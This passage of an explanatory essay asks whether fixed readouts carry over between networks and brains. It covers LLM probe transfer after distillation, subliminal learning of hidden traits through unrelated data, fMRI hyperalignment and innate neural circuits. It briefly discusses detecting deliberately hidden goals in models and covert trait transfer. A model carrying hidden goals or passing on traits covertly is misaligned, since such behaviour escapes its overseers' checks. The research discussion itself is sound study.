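| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 |

In the chat models, the direction turned by 17 to 34 degrees and the AUC changed by −0.006 to +0.027. On prompts from other benchmarks, the probes were less accurate to begin with, but they lost at most 0.015 in any successor. Because the training set had only 450 prompts, the actual losses could be somewhat larger.

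An angle of 35 degrees is small compared with the roughly 89 degrees that a random rotation would typically produce in the Llama model's 4,096 dimensions. If the classes form equal round clouds, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps a fraction cos θ of their separation. For the distilled Llama model, this would lower the AUC from 0.93 to about 0.89, close to the 0.897 that Tsatsos measured. The probes did slightly better than this prediction in all four distilled models, possibly because part of the rotation lies in directions that don't affect a probe's output.

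The thresholds transferred less well. At their original thresholds, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless but alarming requests in the base models, and 38% to 68% in the distilled models. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if they all shift by the same amount. As in the snake example, a fixed detector also needs the scale and offset of the activations to stay the same.

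Tsatsos also reviews earlier work with similar results. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models with deliberately hidden goals. The directions they used to detect the hidden behaviour transferred well between models with the same base, but not across different bases. A common base doesn't guarantee transfer, though. Kissane and colleagues found that a dictionary of features from one base model worked almost perfectly on its chat version, but a dictionary from a small Gemma model reconstructed the activations of its chat version poorly.

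Steering vectors are a harder test, because researchers add them to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained such vectors to improve mathematical reasoning and swapped them between related models. Most swaps helped, but much less than a model's own vectors did. Between Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version, the swap gave 28% of the full gain.

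The same tools need an alignment step when the models have no common origin. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) first learned a map between the residual streams of two models, then used it to move a probe from the one with 70 million parameters to the one with 160 million. Without retraining, the probe was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model.

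### Subliminal learning

Models with a common origin also share directions in weight space. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. For example, if a teacher model that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers, a student model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too.

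Their theory depends on shared starting weights, and a simplified version takes a few lines. Suppose that the teacher's training changed its weights by a small amount Δ. This changes its outputs by about JΔ, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student that starts from the same weights and takes one gradient step towards the teacher's outputs changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The inner product of this step with Δ is

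Δ·(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the inputs were. A student with different starting weights has a different matrix K in place of its own J. The inner product becomes ηΔᵀKᵀJΔ, which can have either sign, even if the two models initially gave the same outputs.

The shared directions don't have to be axes. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained students on numbers generated by a teacher whose activations had been shifted by a chosen vector. The students' activations shifted in a similar direction, even when the vector was random.

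Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared initialisation is required. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found exceptions. They varied what teacher and student had in common before the teacher acquired its preference, and counted the students whose preference exceeded that of every control. They had to train some of the models themselves because the published models meant to differ in initial weights did not. The table gives the number of students that exceeded every control and the median rise, in percentage points, in their probability of naming the animal. "Data" means the order of the training data for Pythia and the choice of training data for OLMo.

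| Teacher and student share | Pythia: students above all controls | Pythia: median rise | OLMo: students above all controls | OLMo: median rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Initial weights, not data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data, not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer was by far the strongest when both models came from the same trained model. Sharing only the initial weights helped in Pythia but not in OLMo, so that advantage can apparently disappear over a full training run. A recently shared base model is therefore a much more reliable source of common coordinates than a shared random initialization.

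The transfer between unrelated models doesn't show that their hidden coordinates agree. The student learns from the teacher's outputs, which are numbered the same way wherever the vocabularies match. In a related experiment, Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for its most likely next words. When they excluded animal names from the comparison, almost nothing transferred from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million. Some transfer remained when teacher and student came from the same model.

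Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small added set. Tang and colleagues, however, observed it in a smaller model with all weights trained.

### Neither sufficient nor necessary

In the best case, a privileged basis limits the map between two networks to a reordering of the units, but with independent seeds every reordering is equally likely. A common origin keeps the map close to the identity as long as further training doesn't change the networks too much.

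| | Independent seeds | Recent common origin |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged basis | The units may match, but in an unknown order, so a fixed readout of one unit fails | A fixed readout can work |
| No privileged basis | An unknown rotation separates the networks, so a fixed readout of one direction fails | A fixed readout can work, in any direction |

A privileged basis is therefore not sufficient for a fixed readout, and the probes show that it isn't necessary either. The residual stream does have some unusual axes, but the probes' success doesn't depend on them. Suppose someone had rotated a base model's stream by R before the further training and adjusted the surrounding weights to match. With gradient descent, the successor's activations y would become Ry and the probe's weights w would become Rw. The probe's output would stay the same, because (Rw)·(Ry) = w·y. With Adam, the further training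 would take a somewhat different path, but both models would still start from the same coordinates.

### Searching for the right unit

Searching a new network for the unit that responds best to snakes is an alignment step, because the search uses that network's responses. With only 1,000 units, anyone with a few labelled pictures of snakes could do it by testing each one. This is a good reason to care about shared axes, since picking one unit from a list takes far less information than finding an arbitrary direction.

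Other ways of searching also need data from the new network. Git Re-Basin, a method that Piven and colleagues use to compare networks, can match units by their weights alone, without showing the networks any pictures, but it still needs the new network's weights. One could also renumber the units of every network by a common rule, such as from least to most active, but that requires measuring their activity, and the result would be fragile. If the average activity of 1,000 units is spread evenly between 0 and 1, neighbours in the ranking differ by only about 0.001, so small differences between two networks would scramble the order.

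Building the search into the readout doesn't avoid the problem either. A rule such as "read the unit that responds most to this picture" can be written in advance, but the weights it produces depend on the new network. In network C, one picture of a snake identifies the right unit, because only the second unit responds to it. The rule works only if something other than the readout has already established that the picture shows a snake.

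## Whether a circuit wired before learning could read the cortex

Many people feel uneasy when they just think of a snake. The innate alarm circuit imagined earlier could produce this unease only if it received a signal whenever the person thought about snakes. The obvious source is the cortical cells that have come to represent snakes, but a genetically wired connection from those cells would be a fixed readout.

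### The argument in premises

1. Genes specify the circuit's connections without any data on what the cells of this particular cortex represent.
2. Which cells come to represent snakes depends on learning and varies between individuals.
3. A connection carries the activity of the cells it starts from, whatever those cells have come to represent.

If all three are true, a connection that carries the snake signal in one brain carries something else in another, so an innate circuit can't detect the learned concept through direct wiring alone.

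The first premise doesn't require the wiring to come before the concept. *The heritability of human values* criticises this line of thought from the standpoint of behaviour genetics. One reply to that essay points out that innate rewards change as the body develops, as when sex drive rises at puberty. By then a child has long known what people look like. Connections that matured at puberty would still miss the right cells unless their growth depended on how those cells respond, and such growth is an alignment step.

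Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, describes the problem in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts out untrained, and a Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, where genes specify the circuits. In his example, his acquaintance Rita says something that implies he is stupid. Some pattern of firing in his cortex represents the remark, and that pattern has to reach an innate circuit that makes people want to be liked. Byrnes rejects the answer that the genome connects these particular neurons to the circuit, because it doesn't explain how the genome could single them out. He also rejects the answer that the brain learns the connection, because it leaves open where the training signal comes from.

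In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner (2022) compares the genome to a programmer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, nobody can write code that will reliably find the AI's concept of a tree among its activations. Turner infers that genes can't specify a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death, family or a sunk cost, because such concepts probably won't form at a predictable "neural address". He makes an exception for sensory signals. Retinal cells have predictable addresses, so genes could connect a crude detector of cute faces to them. Turner once put the chance that the genome accesses several interesting mental events at about 8%, and later lowered it to 3%.

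In *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology*, Ellis and Solms go further and rule out innate cognitive modules anywhere in the neocortex. But the argument above would hold even if genes shaped the cortex in great detail, as long as they left open which cells represent snakes.

Natural selection has selected wiring across an enormous number of earlier brains. As with a readout trained on a thousand other networks, this helps only to the extent that the brains share a coordinate frame, so the argument depends mostly on the second premise.

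### Which cells respond in different people

For some concepts the second premise is hard to doubt. In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues described neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that each respond to one particular person or object, whether shown in a photograph or in some other form. One patient had a cell that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston, and that response can't have been genetically specified. Faces and snakes have been around for much longer, so evolution might have wired in responses to them, and we need data to tell whether the premise holds there.

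Most of the human data come from functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Khosla and colleagues compared native axes with rotated ones in several kinds of neural data and reported that the native axes are consistent between individuals. In sensory cortex, the tuning of single voxels thus recurs from person to person more than the tuning of random mixtures of voxels would.

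Whole areas also respond similarly across people. *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* compared nine regions that respond selectively to categories such as faces, in eight people who saw the same 515 images. The median correlation between people was 0.71 when each region's response was treated as a single number (univariate) and 0.47 when the comparison used the pattern within the region (multivariate).

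Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Convergent transformations of visual representation in brains and models*, compared the geometry of people's responses area by area. Eight participants viewed thousands of scenes over a year. To prevent session timing from creating false agreement, the researchers compared one person's first viewing of an image with another person's second viewing. Agreement was strongest in early visual cortex and weaker, though still significant, in parts of the prefrontal cortex. The measure was a form of RSA, so it hardly depends on which voxel is which within an area. But they paired areas by anatomy, without searching for the best match, so the areas do have a common index.

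Noise doesn't explain all of the remaining disagreement. Two brains are typically less similar to each other than repeated measurements of the same brain are, according to Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*.

The evidence for language is less direct. De Varda and colleagues matched the units of their 12 language models to voxels in people reading sentences, in two experiments with eight and six participants. When they rotated the models' activations, the average correlation fell from 0.065 to 0.054 (about 17%) in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 (about 27%) in the other, and it fell for every model in both. Because they rotated only the models, this shows that the models' native axes resemble voxel tuning more than arbitrary axes do. It doesn't compare one person's voxels with another's. The match is also very weak, since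 a correlation of 0.07 captures about 0.5% of the variance. The experimenters had also first located each participant's language network with a separate task, which is itself an alignment step.

### A voxel is not a cell

Human cortex has tens of thousands of neurons per cubic millimetre, so a voxel 2 millimetres on a side, with a volume of 8 cubic millimetres, contains hundreds of thousands of them. Its signal roughly follows their combined activity. Shuffling the responses among the neurons within each voxel would leave the scan looking the same, but a connection from any one neuron would carry a different signal. Voxel responses that recur across people therefore show that small regions agree, but not that the same cell does the same thing in two brains.

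A fixed readout can still use regional agreement. Suppose that in some area 10% of the cells respond to faces, 2% to snakes and 2% to ropes, but the particular cells vary at random from brain to brain. Genes could specify connections from 1,000 of the area's cells without regard to what each one does. About 100 of those cells would be active for a face and about 20 for a snake, so a threshold of 60 would detect faces in practically every brain. Counting active cells would not reliably distinguish a snake from a rope, because each would activate about 20, and which activated a few more would vary by chance between brains.

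A circuit wired before learning could read a concept that has its own cortical region from that region's total activity, without anyone identifying the cells involved. It couldn't distinguish two concepts that activate the same region equally.

### Hyperalignment and drift

In 2011, James Haxby and colleagues introduced hyperalignment, which captures detail that anatomical alignment misses. They scanned people watching a feature film and used Procrustes to rotate each person's voxel responses, in a part of the cortex that helps recognise objects, into a common space. Then they trained classifiers on some people's responses to pictures and tested them on someone else's. With anatomical alignment alone, the classifiers beat chance but did clearly worse than a classifier trained on the person's own data. After hyperalignment, they did about as well as that classifier.

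A fixed readout can thus get some information from anatomical position, but reading much of the finer pattern requires data from the new brain. Some of this limitation may come from the scanner, because its voxel grid divides each brain in slightly different places.

Even within one animal, the cortex may not respond to the same stimulus in the same way for long. Schoonover and colleagues (2021) recorded responses to odours in the olfactory cortex of mice over several weeks. A linear classifier trained on the first day's responses was close to chance after 32 days. Neuroscientists call this change representational drift, and its speed depends on the area and the stimulus. Marks and Goard (2021) found that in the primary visual cortex of mice, responses to simple gratings stayed fairly stable while responses to natural films drifted.

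Where drift is fast, innate connections that happened to reach the right cells would stop working unless the changes cancelled out in the circuit's summed input.

### What gives a cortical cell an address

The third premise is true of any wire, but it is not an obstacle if learning reliably places the concept in cells that a growing connection can find. Artificial networks are a poor guide because the hidden units of a layer are usually interchangeable before training. A cortical cell has a position, a molecular type and a set of inputs before the animal has learned anything. Swapping a cell in the visual cortex with one in the auditory cortex would not produce an equally likely brain. The reordering argument therefore applies at best approximately, and only to cells of the same type in the same small patch.

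| What genes can provide | What it supplies | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Maps of the retina and other sensory surfaces | Agreement in index | A place in the visual field, for example, but not what is there |
| Areas in reliable positions | Agreement in index | A region, for concepts that change its overall activity |
| Molecular cell types | Agreement in index | All the cells of one type |
| A detector that trains a readout | An alignment step | Any pattern of cells that the readout can learn |

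Neighbouring points on the retina project to neighbouring points in the primary visual cortex, V1. A fixed connection can therefore pick out activity caused by something in one corner of the visual field, as it can in a convolutional layer. Picking out activity caused by a particular orientation is harder. *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* reports that voxels with opposite preferences are intermingled within small patches of V1, so a connection to the right patch could still pick up the wrong preference.

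At a larger scale, The Transmitter's *Reverse engineering neural circuits* describes clusters of cells that specialise in categories of objects, and even in abstract meanings. Their layout is quite consistent across people, which the article takes as a strong sign of innate scaffolding. This doesn't necessarily mean that genes specify the categories. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* notes that artificial networks develop units selective for particular classes without any information about the biological importance of faces or food. The cause doesn't matter for a fixed readout, as long as the response appears in the same place every time.

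Turner considers whether learning always puts the concept of a person in roughly the same place. He objects that functional areas develop very differently in people born blind. A circuit that read from the usual place would fail in them, yet they care about other people. This is good evidence that such a circuit isn't necessary for caring about people, but sighted people could still have one that contributes. The areas also don't always move. Ratan Murty and colleagues reported in 2020 that when people born blind explored model faces with their hands, a face-selective response appeared close to where sighted people have their face area.

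Molecular types could narrow the address further. Growing connections use molecular labels to find their targets, and researchers can distinguish roughly a hundred types of cortical cell by gene activity. Suppose an area has 10 million cells, divided evenly into 100 types and 1,000 patches. Picking out one cell takes about 23 bits. Its type and patch together supply about 17 of them, which leaves 100 candidates, and a circuit could connect to all of them.

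Even if a circuit wired before learning connects to precisely specified cortical cells, it can't use them to detect snakes unless learning makes those cells represent snakes. Cortical cell types differ in their connections and electrical behaviour, but nobody has found a type reserved for one learned concept.

In the sense of smell, molecular labels do determine what a cell responds to. Nearly every sensory cell in a mouse's nose has a single type of odour receptor, and cells with the same receptor send their signals to the same few points in the olfactory bulb. In 2011, Sosulski and colleagues traced the connections from these points. They found a similar pattern across animals in the connections to the cortical amygdala, which takes part in innate reactions to smells. The connections to the olfactory cortex, where Schoonover and colleagues later found drift, were spread out with no apparent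 order. Innate reactions to smells therefore seem to rely on a pathway whose index is fixed at the nose rather than on reading the olfactory cortex.

### An innate detector can train a readout

Finding the snake cells in a new brain requires another sign that a snake is in view, which an innate detector could provide. *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering*, an earlier post in Byrnes's series, notes that the brain processes vision in two places, the visual cortex and the superior colliculus. The colliculus is part of the brainstem and receives signals from the retina, so genes could wire a crude detector there.

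The training rule can be very simple. Let x be the cortical activations, w the weights of the readout, and s the detector's signal, which is 1 for a snake and 0 for anything else. After each input, the weights change by

η(s − w·x)x

where η is the learning rate. This is a step of gradient descent on the squared error. Suppose the weights start at zero, η is 0.25 and the animal sees one snake. The three networks of the running example then give:

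| Network | Activations for the snake | New weights | Output for snake, rope, flower |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 1, 0, −0.5 |
| B | (1.2, 1.6) | (0.3, 0.4) | 1, 0, −0.5 |
| C | (0, 2) | (0, 0.5) | 1, 0, −0.5 |

The weights differ but the outputs are the same, because this rule is equivariant. Genes would have to specify only the detector, the learning rule and where the readout's output goes. The networks wouldn't even need the same geometry, as long as each one separated snakes from other things in a way that the readout could learn. (One snake is enough here only because the example is so small.)

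The readout can become better than the detector that trained it. If the detector misses half of all snakes at random and never fires for anything else, a sufficiently flexible readout learns to output about 0.5 for snakes and 0 otherwise, and a threshold of 0.25 detects every snake. Systematic errors don't average out, so if the detector also fires for coiled ropes, the readout learns to fire for them too.

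Byrnes proposes a mechanism of this kind for imprinting. A gosling forms a lasting attachment to a conspicuous object that it sees 13 to 16 hours after hatching. The object is usually its mother, but it can be a boot or a box. In Byrnes's sketch, the bird's equivalent of the superior colliculus detects anything roughly like a mother and trains a readout of the bird's learned visual signals. The readout's weights stop changing after the critical period. He finds this plausible but says he hasn't read enough of the literature to know whether it is correct.

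Drift would be a problem for the last step, because frozen weights would gradually stop working if the code they read kept changing, as it does in the olfactory cortex of mice. Either the relevant visual code is stable for as long as the gosling needs it, or something continues to adjust the readout.

Fear of snakes may need even less innate machinery. Heyes, Chater and Dwyer, in *Sinking In*, argue that evolution acts on peripheral parts of cognition, and that attention, rather than a special learning mechanism, prepares us to learn some fears. Innate circuits might only need to make people look at snake-like shapes, which would give ordinary learning more chances to connect those shapes with fear.

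The general idea of innate training signals predates this debate. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes its author's 2016 suggestion that evolution has probably built many specific cost functions, which train different parts of the cortex.

### Concepts that no sense organ can detect

One commenter on Turner's essay argues that imprinting refutes it. The commenter says evolution solved the problem with simple innate proxies that match a learned circuit early in life and are then replaced by it. Turner replies that the known examples all depend on things an animal can sense directly, which he had already made an exception for. He doesn't see what the proxy could be for a concept such as being cheated.

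Another commenter objects that the relevant signals include the state of the body. Long before the cortex evolved, animals had circuits that regulated hunger, fear and mating. The cortex learns to predict the signals from these circuits, so thinking about an armed stranger sets off the old fear response. Turner agrees that his essay should have discussed these older circuits, but asks for evidence that they give the genome access to abstract concepts.

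Part of this dispute is about what counts as access. If the cortex learns to predict a body signal, the innate circuits receive something that tracks the concept, but through a learned connection. This is consistent with the three premises, which only rule out a connection with no alignment step. But it weakens Turner's broader conclusion that genes can't tie values closely to learned concepts, at least for concepts that reliably come with a bodily state.

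For social concepts, Byrnes suggests that training on one's own experiences can carry over to those of others. A readout learns to predict a wince from the cortical pattern for "my stomach is getting punched". The pattern for someone else's stomach getting punched overlaps with it, so the readout responds weakly to that too. An innate circuit could then react to other people's feelings without any detector for them. In a separate paper, Byrnes combines this kind of learning, which he places in the amygdala, with visual detectors in the superior colliculus and with brainstem signals that direct attention and change the learning rate. He presents both accounts as sketches and asks researchers to find out how the actual circuits work.
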